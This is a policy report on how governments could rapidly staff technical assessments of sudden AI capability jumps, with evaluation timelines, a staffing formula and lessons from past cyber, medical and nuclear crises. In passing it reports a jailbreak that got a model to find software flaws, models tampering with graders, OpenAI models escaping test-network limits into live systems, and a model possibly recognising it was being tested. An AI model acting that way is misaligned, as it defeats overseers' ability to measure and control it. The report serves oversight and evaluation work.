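# How governments could bring in technical experts quickly to assess a sudden jump in AI capability

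## What must a government find out in the first days after an AI capability jump, and who can do it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A handful of companies build nearly all frontier models, and governments learn what the models can do mainly by testing them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does this testing. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it.

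When a model turns out far stronger than anyone forecast, officials may have only days to decide whether to warn hospitals and power companies, ask the developer to hold back a release, or do nothing. Most of the people who could advise them work outside government, in AI companies, universities and research organisations. Whether a government can bring in the right ones quickly depends first on what its officials need to know.

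### Jumps, evaluations and elicitation

A capability jump is a sudden, larger than expected rise in what the best AI systems can do, in at least one area that matters for security. Identifying one requires a recorded expectation to compare against, and UK AISI has one for hacking. It sets models a collection of hacking tasks, measures or estimates how long a human expert needs for each, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both performed well above that trend. AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A jump can also happen without a new product. A later version of Mythos Preview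 completed a simulated attack that the earlier version had failed to complete.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. One example is The Last Ones, a mock company network that UK AISI built. The model starts with access to the network and must work through 32 steps to take it over completely, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

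Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it part science and part craft, and lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line, drawing many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The simplest technique is to let the model work for longer. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and a test normally caps how many they may use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of the hacking tasks that the best current models could reliably finish from about 2 hours to about 14, so an official who saw only the 2-hour figure would have badly underestimated the danger.

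### An invented case

Companies usually notice a jump first. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. In OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two versions of Astra, with their cyber safeguards off, had beaten the institute's hardest mock network in every completed run.

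The following case is invented and starts above that level. On a Thursday evening, an AI company calls its government about an unreleased model called Tern. In four days of internal tests, Tern found three previously unknown flaws in software that runs hospital networks and electricity substations. It wrote a working attack for each, and the attacks succeeded on test networks with defenders watching. Two engineers set up the runs, and nobody has checked how much they helped. The computing bill was very large. The company had planned to release Tern in three weeks. A newspaper has already heard a garbled version of the story, and ministers want an answer by Monday.

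### The questions

Officials in that position need answers to six questions:

1. Is the reported ability real?
2. How far does it reach?
3. Who can use it?
4. Do the safeguards hold?
5. Could rivals or open models soon match it?
6. How sure are the assessors?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier, broader list of what officials should know. It also included the developer's safety culture and commercial pressures, what the previous generation of models could do, and how well anyone understood the new system. This information matters for deciding how far to trust the company's account, but it can wait a day or two.

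To check that the ability is real, someone outside the company has to repeat the result. This can confirm a claim or show that it was overstated. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI tested it jointly and found it well behind the leading models. On 41 tasks built around real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. With Tern, evaluators would rerun the attacks from a clean start without the two engineers, and would check that the three flaws were previously unknown.

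How far the jump reaches is harder to establish, because success in one setting carries over only partly to another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra's success rate on Irregular's hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for OpenAI's previous model, but neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on mock networks with no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A model that has improved this much at finding software flaws may also have improved at biology or chemistry, and the developer's engineers may not have checked.

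An attack that requires a team of experts and expensive computing is a different threat from one that a novice can run. UK AISI notes that attackers differ in their skill at drawing out a model's abilities, their knowledge of the field and their access to computing power, so evaluators can imitate a weak attacker or a strong one. Cost alone is a poor barrier, since a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with a weaker Chinese model. To learn how much a model helps a novice, researchers have to watch people attempt tasks with and without it, which is slow.

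Safeguards need a separate test because evaluators usually switch them off when measuring ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), up from 59% for the previous model. About one request in twelve still got through, and a determined attacker tries more than once. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the refusal rate does not reflect its monitoring of accounts. Neither refusals nor monitoring will help if somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so the assessment should also cover the security of the company's computers.

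The fifth question sets the deadline for everything else, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, whose weights were due out within days of the joint test, fits that estimate. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, about as far as a leading closed model from February. It also finished the whole attack once in ten tries, 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. AISI warns that the gap is weak evidence of whether open models will copy the latest jumps as fast.

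In the first days, assessors cannot be very sure of their findings, and they are more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour testers find as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, adds that a claim about a model's ability describes only the test set-up unless it explains how testers elicited that ability. Small samples add to the uncertainty. UK AISI's estimates for the longest hacking tasks are based on six tasks, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer show the limit of the model's ability.

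### The people

No single profession covers the six questions.

| Question | Who answers it | Their work on Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Model evaluators, cyber specialists | Repeat the attacks without the company's engineers |
| How far does it reach? | Elicitation engineers; cyber, biology and chemistry specialists | Give Tern more time and better tools, then harder targets and other fields |
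| Who can use it? | Cyber specialists, elicitation engineers | Repeat the attacks with less money and less skill |
| Do safeguards hold? | Evaluators who specialise in attacking safeguards, security staff | Try to get past refusals; check who could copy the weights |
| Could others match it? | Model evaluators, intelligence analysts | Run the same tests on rival and open models |
| How sure are we? | Statisticians | Put error bars on results and point out thin samples |

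Somebody must then turn the results into advice. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out how hard it is to get from a benchmark score to a level of risk, and a minister cannot act on a result like "39% of hard challenges". In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave its public message on AI hacking a title any company director could understand, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Whoever does this for Tern must understand the tests well enough to know which simplifications are false.

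*Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), is the fullest attempt to classify the AI side of this workforce. It groups "AI security talent" into eight categories and sketches seven imagined crises, naming the categories each would need. The last column below counts how often each category is named.

| Category | What its members do | Crises that need it (of 7) |
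|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test abilities, attack models to find weaknesses | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Study how models work and how to control them | 6 |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Analyse what happens when several models interact | 4 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Watch running models, roll them back or shut them down | 4 |
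| Adversarial defence | Protect weights, remove hidden backdoors | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or sensitive training data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check security controls against official standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Block jailbreaks and misuse of deployed models | 0 |

An appendix adds a ninth group, security engineering, for people who protect data centres and stored weights. Model evaluation is the only category needed in every crisis, and it is the core of the work on Tern. The typology leaves out biologists, chemists and ordinary cyber specialists because LawAI expects them to join the same teams from their own agencies.

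That arrangement works only if the two groups understand each other. LawAI's interviewees described people with world-class expertise in both AI and a second field as "exceedingly rare", partly because each field takes years to learn and AI knowledge goes out of date quickly for anyone who steps away from it. Government hiring worsens the shortage because it tends to reward traditional credentials. One interviewee also said that people who combine AI and biology were steadily leaving government. Without such people, a virologist and a machine-learning engineer must build a common vocabulary from scratch, which usually takes longer than the crisis lasts. This evidence comes from interviews rather than a head count, though none of it is surprising.

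Some of the necessary knowledge is also secret. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the ability to build national security information into tests as one advantage of state evaluators. For Tern, that information might include which substations run the affected software. Outsiders can supply much of the skill, but they need government colleagues who hold that information.

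### Why bring people in only for the emergency?

LawAI gives four reasons to use a surge, a short-term increase in expert staff lasting from days to a few months, rather than hire everyone permanently. First, permanently employing hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries would cost too much, and federal pay ceilings probably forbid it. Second, the people with the most current knowledge work at the frontier, mostly outside government. Third, a surge can draw on different skills as threats change. Fourth, it can move faster than ordinary recruitment, but only if officials have prepared it beforehand. The second reason is the strongest for a capability jump, because the most useful evaluators are those who worked on the latest models last month.

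Most of these proposals were written for AI crises in general. LawAI's seven scenarios include a sabotaged power-grid defence system, a spying program that escapes its test network and a pathogen designed with AI help, and in most of them harm is already under way or close. Wasil and colleagues likewise planned for loss of control, stolen weights and biological weapons. In such plans, assessing what a model can do is one task among many, alongside containment, forensics and repair. The LawAI scenario closest to Tern is the theft of a model with strong biological design skills, where the first job is to judge the danger. That scenario calls for only two of the eight categories, model evaluation and adversarial defence, so a team for a capability jump could be smaller and more specialised than a general AI crisis force.

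A government would need to plan its response in advance. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated government response capabilities against a range of imagined AI crises and judged that most would not be ready in time without specific preparation. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did the scoring themselves, so the result is rough. They rated readiness somewhat higher for cyber and biological crises, because existing agencies could take on part of the work.

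### Three depths of answer

A first answer takes days, and much of it concerns what nobody can yet rule out. Officials can get into trouble by demanding certainty immediately or by treating the first answer as final. OpenAI's August statement on Astra was a first answer of this kind. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published a week after the model's release, gave more detail. It covered the model's ability and safeguards, compared it with rivals, and included error bars, all marked as preliminary. For Tern, a good first answer might be that two of the three attacks work without the engineers' help, the third is unclear, and nobody has tested the safeguards. That would be enough to justify reversible steps, such as asking the company to delay release and quietly alerting the makers of the affected software.

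A usable assessment takes weeks. According to a statement quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, OpenAI took about four weeks to go from saying it could not "rule out" that Astra was Critical to firmly finding that it was. By this stage, evaluators should have tested Tern at several computing budgets, attacked its safeguards and run the same tests on its rivals. Ministers could then decide whether to press for conditions on its release and what to tell hospitals and grid operators.

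A full assessment takes months, because parts of it need preparation before they can begin. Trials with human volunteers need recruits and a safe design. Tests hard enough for Tern may not exist yet. After Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones, UK AISI had to build a series of harder networks, and Astra has now beaten the hardest of those. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, a full assessment of Tern could arrive at about the same time as a downloadable model that can do the same things. The government would therefore have to base its main decisions on the usable assessment.

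## How long does it take to evaluate a new AI model, and do more people make it faster?

Recent evaluations of new models took from a few days to about a month. Extra people can shorten some of that time, but evaluators spend the rest waiting for access, for long runs to finish, and for a few experienced people to decide what the results mean.

### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators can't start until they have access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, evaluators can download them. Otherwise the developer must grant access, and the kind of access limits what they can learn. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal values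 and train it further on their own data. White-box access is full access to the model. The paper suggests grey-box access for a model with a significant capability jump. A few people on each side settle the terms of access, and adding more people would not make this faster.

The next step is set-up, in which engineers get the model running with the right tools and settings. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes this step in unusual detail. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with public weights, and CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers, in the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check the installation. Small set-up mistakes can affect results, as the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends.

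Engineers must also seal off the test network. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A second team cannot safely begin work on a model like Tern until the first has done this.

The first runs use existing tests, which a team can easily divide among its members as long as there is enough computing power and the developer does not cap the number of requests. CAISI, for example, gave GLM-5.2 nine ability tests in hacking, software, science and mathematics, as well as tests of its safeguards.

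Elicitation is harder to divide among people. One group can work on hacking while another works on biology, but people have to share the tricks they find with everyone else, and good tricks tend to come from people who know the latest models well. Extra people can run more attempts at the same time, but they can't make a single attempt finish sooner, and attempts can be long. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on its mock networks, and the model was still making progress at the limit.

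To interpret a score, evaluators need to know how well people do on the same task. They can prepare some of these comparisons in advance, as UK AISI did for The Last Ones. An uplift study, which measures how much the model helps people with a task, can't start until evaluators have the model. More staff can supervise more volunteers, but if the task takes a volunteer two weeks, the study takes at least two weeks.

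Evaluators then check whether the scores accurately reflect the model's abilities. A model can cheat by looking up a published solution or tampering with the program that marks its answers. CAISI's published research on cheating appears on a page from NIST, the standards institute that houses it. The page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also gives the centre's new official name. Failures can mislead too. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, UK AISI's mock industrial network, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so evaluators learned little about its skill with industrial controls. To find such problems, evaluators have to read long records of what the model did. Newcomers with a relevant background can join this step more easily than any other.

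A few people again write up the evaluation, because somebody has to weigh all the results together. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks companies to disclose how long their safety staff had to consider the results before a release. It treats a few hours or days as a sign that the review was rushed.

| Step | Can more people speed it up? |
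|---|---|
| Access | No |
| Set-up | Slightly |
| First runs | Yes, if there is enough computing power |
| Elicitation | Partly; it depends on a few skilled people |
| Human comparison | Partly; each trial has a minimum length |
| Checking for cheating and errors | Yes |
| Writing up | Slightly |

### How long real evaluations took

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July. Anyone could have downloaded the model throughout those 22 days. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights at the time, with hacking skills similar to those of a leading closed model from February. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks.

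CAISI and UK AISI published joint preliminary results on Kimi K3 after a week. CAISI had evaluated an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, within the month of its release in November 2025. Ready-made tests probably account for much of this speed.

CAISI also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) credits this work with exposing significant security vulnerabilities. The May evaluation covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's later comparison with GLM-5.2 shows a way to save time. For one set of hacking challenges, CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the tasks and estimated its overall score with a statistical method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

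1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Once many models have attempted the same tasks, evaluators know roughly how hard each task is and can estimate a new model's ability from its results on a sample of them. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Relying on a sample is riskier after a capability jump, because the new model may be good at different things from earlier models.

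UK AISI was better placed when it began evaluating Mythos Preview. It had been building tests since 2023, and Anthropic had not released the model to the public. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. AISI found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

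The US response was less orderly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CAISI was testing Mythos Preview and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was using it. CISA, the agency that helps banks and power plants defend their networks, had no access to the model.

The first results on Mythos Preview soon went out of date. UK AISI tested a later version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research group, found that having two versions, an early one and a much stronger one from April, had confused the public debate over how good the model was. It estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. An evaluation team therefore has to record exactly which version it tested, and may have to repeat part of the work before a release.

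The shortest documented tests took place before the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and UK AISI each had less than a week with the model, Charnock and colleagues report, although at least 20 business days is appropriate for most models under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo ran into this kind of problem when Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely behaved deceptively in its tests. It worried that the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

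Neither CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 nor UK AISI's on Mythos Preview gives the number of people involved, so these cases cannot show how much a bigger team would have helped.

### The export-control episode of June 2026

In June 2026, US officials acted against a frontier model within days of its release. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

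*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to a phone call on 11 June about another subject, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

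The next day, a Friday, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Department, requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This was a new use of export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously held that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

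Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Meanwhile, Anthropic was improving its classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, and that Anthropic made more. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before.

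On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had shown its next model to the government and, at the government's request, would release it first to a small group of partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identifies the model as GPT-5.6. A week later OpenAI was still holding daily technical talks with officials about a wider release, which the officials eventually approved.

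#### Who did the technical assessment?

Officials and journalists give different accounts of the basis for the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress it was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

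Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a much smaller role for CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the tests had little influence on the outcome. CAISI had just as little influence on the decisions on GPT-5.6. The NSA may have had more influence. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's release, when security officials had lost trust in Anthropic because of which companies it was letting use the earlier Mythos model.

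These accounts can all be true. Government staff had tested the model, and a US official told Axios that they ran further tests after the problem came up. No public evidence shows that anyone in government had checked Amazon's specific claim before the letter was sent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

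The most useful early check was to compare the model with weaker ones, because a way around its safeguards matters less if weaker models will do the same thing without it. Anthropic stated on the evening of the order that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that all eight other models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. However, Anthropic had a great deal to gain from this conclusion, and it had sent Moussouris the report.

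Officials also worried, reasonably, that a trick that reveals something harmless today might reveal something dangerous with more work, because Fable contained the abilities of Mythos behind a screen. Finding out what else a trick can reveal can take weeks. Running the same prompts on a few other models takes perhaps a day, and a small independent team could have done it before the weekend was over. The results would not have settled the matter, but they would have given officials a neutral answer to Anthropic's main objection.

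### A formula for extra staff

Suppose a government does have people it can call. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much time they would save:

days = S + (W + c·m) / (n + p·m)

S is the part of the evaluation, in days, that extra people cannot shorten, and W is the work that people can share, in person-days. The team starts with n insiders, and m newcomers join. Training each newcomer takes c days of an insider's time, and each newcomer then works at a fraction p of an insider's speed.

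In a hypothetical evaluation, S = 4, W = 200 and n = 10. Untrained newcomers need two days of training each and work at half speed (c = 2, p = 0.5). Newcomers who trained beforehand need a quarter of a day each and work at 90% of full speed (c = 0.25, p = 0.9).

| Newcomers | Calculation | Days | Days if all training comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 200/10 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 untrained | 4 + 240/20 | 16 | 18 |
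| 40 untrained | 4 + 280/30 | 13.3 | 18.7 |
| 20 trained | 4 + 205/28 | 11.3 | 11.6 |

Twenty trained people beat forty untrained ones. It would take about 76 untrained newcomers to match them.

Even this estimate is too low for the untrained group, because the formula spreads the training over the whole team when only insiders can do it. The last column assumes, more pessimistically, that the insiders stop all other work to train newcomers and that nobody else produces anything until they finish. Forty untrained newcomers then take slightly longer than twenty. Software engineers call this effect Brooks's law, after Fred Brooks's remark that adding people to a late project makes it later. The true time probably lies between the two columns.

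In this formula, the total never falls below S + c/p, however many newcomers arrive. That minimum is 8 days with untrained people and about 4.3 days with trained ones. Newcomers save time only if the shared work would take the insiders alone longer than c/p, which is 4 days for untrained people.

This matters most for a first answer. Suppose the quick check on Tern involves 30 person-days of shareable work. Ten insiders would finish it in 3 days. Adding 20 untrained newcomers would lengthen that to 3.5 days, while adding 20 trained ones would shorten it to 1.25 days. A government that wants an answer within days should call in only people who already know its tools, and bring in the others for the weeks that follow.

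The formula assumes that the newcomers all arrive on the first day, with contracts signed and access to what they need. It leaves out limits on computing power, which would keep extra people waiting, and the time a large group spends keeping its members informed. It also treats people as interchangeable, although a virologist who is slow with the software may be the only person on the team who can tell whether a biological answer is dangerous. Finally, it measures only speed, and a bigger team might take just as long but produce a much better assessment.

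### AI agents as evaluators

AI agents can now do much of the work that could be divided among more people. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used AI models to judge whether answers complied with dangerous requests. It also used an automated system that invents attacks on a model, tests them and keeps the best. An agent that can finish a 14-hour hacking task can also write and repair test software, and agents can read records of runs far faster than people. People still have to choose what to test, decide whether a surprising result is real and answer for it to a minister.

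In the formula, agents reduce W. If they cut it from 200 person-days to 50, the ten insiders would finish in 9 days alone. Adding 20 untrained newcomers would then save only half a day, while adding 20 trained ones would save three days. Agents therefore make a large untrained reserve less valuable and make the serial steps, such as getting access, a larger share of the total time.

The best agents, however, come from the same few companies whose models governments need to test. An agent from Tern's maker might miss the same flaws Tern misses or grade Tern's work too leniently. Using it might also expose secrets. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and an evaluator asking about weaknesses in particular substations may not want those questions on a company's servers. Safeguards also interfere with testing, since a classifier that flags ordinary debugging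 will also block someone building a hacking test. Evaluators can also lose access to an agent, as a team relying on Fable would have on the evening of 12 June, along with every other customer.

A model with public weights, running on the government's own computers, avoids most of these problems, but it is weaker. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's attack-building tasks, yet it earned only 21% of the available points on the full set, against 57% for Mythos Preview. A Chinese model may also contain hidden backdoors, which it is CAISI's job to look for. Agents from rival companies are stronger, but a rival has a stake in the result. For Tern, it would be sensible to have agents from at least two other companies mark the same runs, and to have people read every case where the agents disagree and a random sample of the rest.

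## How quickly have experts identified new threats in other fields?

In medicine, computer security and nuclear safety, specialists have sometimes identified an unfamiliar threat within hours or days. Working out how much harm it would do nearly always took longer, from weeks to years.

Five cases show how much the time to identify a threat can vary. Omicron was a new variant of the coronavirus. WannaCry was a program that locked computers around the world in 2017. Log4Shell was a flaw in a software component used almost everywhere. Stuxnet was a program built to sabotage Iranian industrial equipment. The fifth case is the radioactive fallout from the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. The times in the table start from the first sign that somebody noticed.

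| Case | First signal | Correct technical description | Reliable estimate of severity | Who did the work | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omicron | 4 November 2021: odd test result | 15 days | About 7 weeks | Private, state and university laboratories | Sequencing network, shared database, linked hospital records |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017: hospitals lose access to computers | Same day for what stopped it; 4 days for how it spread | 2 weeks for its reach; over 2 years for its effect on hospitals | Security companies, later university researchers | Platform for sharing reports, servers for tracking infections |
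| Log4Shell | 24 November 2021: an engineer's report | Same day | 16 days for ease of attack; no firm figure for harm after 7 months | A cloud company's engineer, volunteer programmers, government analysts | Public code, a reporting address, a standard score |
| Fukushima | 11 March 2011: plant loses power | 11 days for a public map of fallout | 1 month for the size of the release; 3 years for health effects | US and Japanese agencies, later a UN committee | Airborne detectors, trained crews |
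| Stuxnet | 17 June 2010: a computer that keeps restarting | About 5 months | No reliable public count of damage after 8 months | Security companies, a control-systems specialist, nuclear analysts | Sharing of samples between companies |

### From the first signal to a description

In November 2021, Lancet Laboratories, a private South African company, was running 18,000 coronavirus tests a day, each checking for three of the virus's genes. BusinessTech's *How South African scientists discovered the troubling omicron variant* credits a junior scientist, Alicia Vermeulen, with noticing on 4 November that one of the three, the S gene, had not shown up in one positive sample. The Express Tribune's *Inside the South African lab that discovered Omicron* reports that just 22 odd results caught the team's attention.

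An earlier variant, Alpha, had produced the same gap, but the laboratories had not seen Alpha since August. On 19 November Raquel Viana, Lancet's head of science, sequenced eight of the samples, reading the virus's whole genetic code. *How South African scientists spotted the Omicron COVID variant* (Cocks, 2021) reports that she found so many mutations that she wondered whether something had gone wrong. Scientists at the National Institute for Communicable Diseases repeated the work over the weekend and at first suspected a mistake too. They then sequenced 32 more samples and found the same variant in 29, according to *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022). On 23 November they entered the data in GISAID, an international database of virus genomes, and found matching sequences from Botswana and Hong Kong. The World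 Health Organization (WHO) heard the next day. It convened its advisers on 26 November and named the variant that day, according to *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (WHO, 2021).

The equivalent work on WannaCry took an afternoon. WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, began spreading at about 9 a.m. British time on a Friday. Marcus Hutchins, an analyst at the security company Kryptos Logic, was supposed to be on holiday. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, which he wrote under the pseudonym MalwareTech (2017), describes how he came back from lunch at 2:30 p.m. to find a threat-sharing platform full of reports from British hospitals. A friend helped him get a copy of the program. When he ran it on an isolated machine, it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address to count infected computers, as he had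 done with several thousand others in the past year.

At about 6:30 p.m. an employee told Hutchins that registering the address had set off the encryption, but Darien Huss, a researcher at another company, had just posted that it had stopped the program. Hutchins ran WannaCry again and nothing happened. When he blocked the address and ran WannaCry once more, it encrypted his test files, which confirmed that Huss was right.

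Experts took longer to establish how WannaCry spread. Many researchers assumed it came by email, as ransomware usually did, and a different ransomware campaign was going out by email that same afternoon. McNeil, in *How did the WannaCry ransomworm spread?*, admits that the security company Malwarebytes spent the whole weekend searching its email records for the source. About four days after the outbreak, Sophos (2017), another security company, concluded that WannaCry was a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening anything. Hutchins had seen his copy scanning for other machines on the Friday and had posted about it, but the email theory persisted.

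Log4Shell's cause was already known when the flaw was reported. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that programmers use to keep records of what their software is doing. An attacker who could get a specially written message into those records could run code on the machine. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the foundation that supports Log4j. The email pointed to the faulty code and included a working demonstration of an attack, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. The engineer didn't need permission to study Log4j because its code was public.

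Experts could identify the fallout from Fukushima quickly, largely because each radioactive substance gives off rays of characteristic energies, which a detector can pick up from an aircraft. The US Energy Department keeps teams for this purpose. The tsunami cut power to the plant on 11 March 2011. Within a week, one of these teams was flying over the area, and on 22 March the department published its first map of the fallout.

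Capable people worked on Stuxnet, but they were slow to identify it. Zetter (2011) begins the story on 17 June 2010, when Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, a small security firm in Belarus, read about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. The American security company Symantec began its own investigation on 13 July. It announced its findings that autumn in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), which mentions "wrong turns" and "frustrating moments".

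Stuxnet was hard to analyse because its real target was industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and few malware analysts knew anything about them. The February update of *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) explains that Stuxnet rewrote the controllers' code and hid the changes from the people operating the equipment. On 15 November, Ralph Langner, a German specialist in such controllers, published an important finding, that Stuxnet fed the controller recorded readings in place of real ones. Symantec confirmed this three months later, according to Langner (2011). Nuclear analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security also noted that the code treated 1,064 Hz as a motor's normal frequency, which officials familiar with Iran's IR-1 centrifuges recognised as the frequency of those machines.

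### What the fast cases shared

In the fast cases, nobody had to assemble a team before the technical work could start. South Africa's sequencing network was set up in March 2020, and *A year of genomic surveillance reveals how the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic unfolded* describes how it had already found another important variant, Beta, in late 2020. Hutchins's employer already had the servers to receive traffic from infected machines. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that registering the web addresses that malware contacts was so routine that somebody was bound to do it.

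The people involved also knew whom to call. Viana phoned a colleague at the national institute, and Hutchins asked a friend for a sample. During the Log4j emergency, private companies in a new partnership with the US cyber agency CISA sent it 17 analyses days before publishing them.

Common formats also saved time. Scientists in South Africa could match their virus to one from Hong Kong because both laboratories had described the virus in the same way in the same database. Government analysts could score Log4Shell with a system that security teams already understood.

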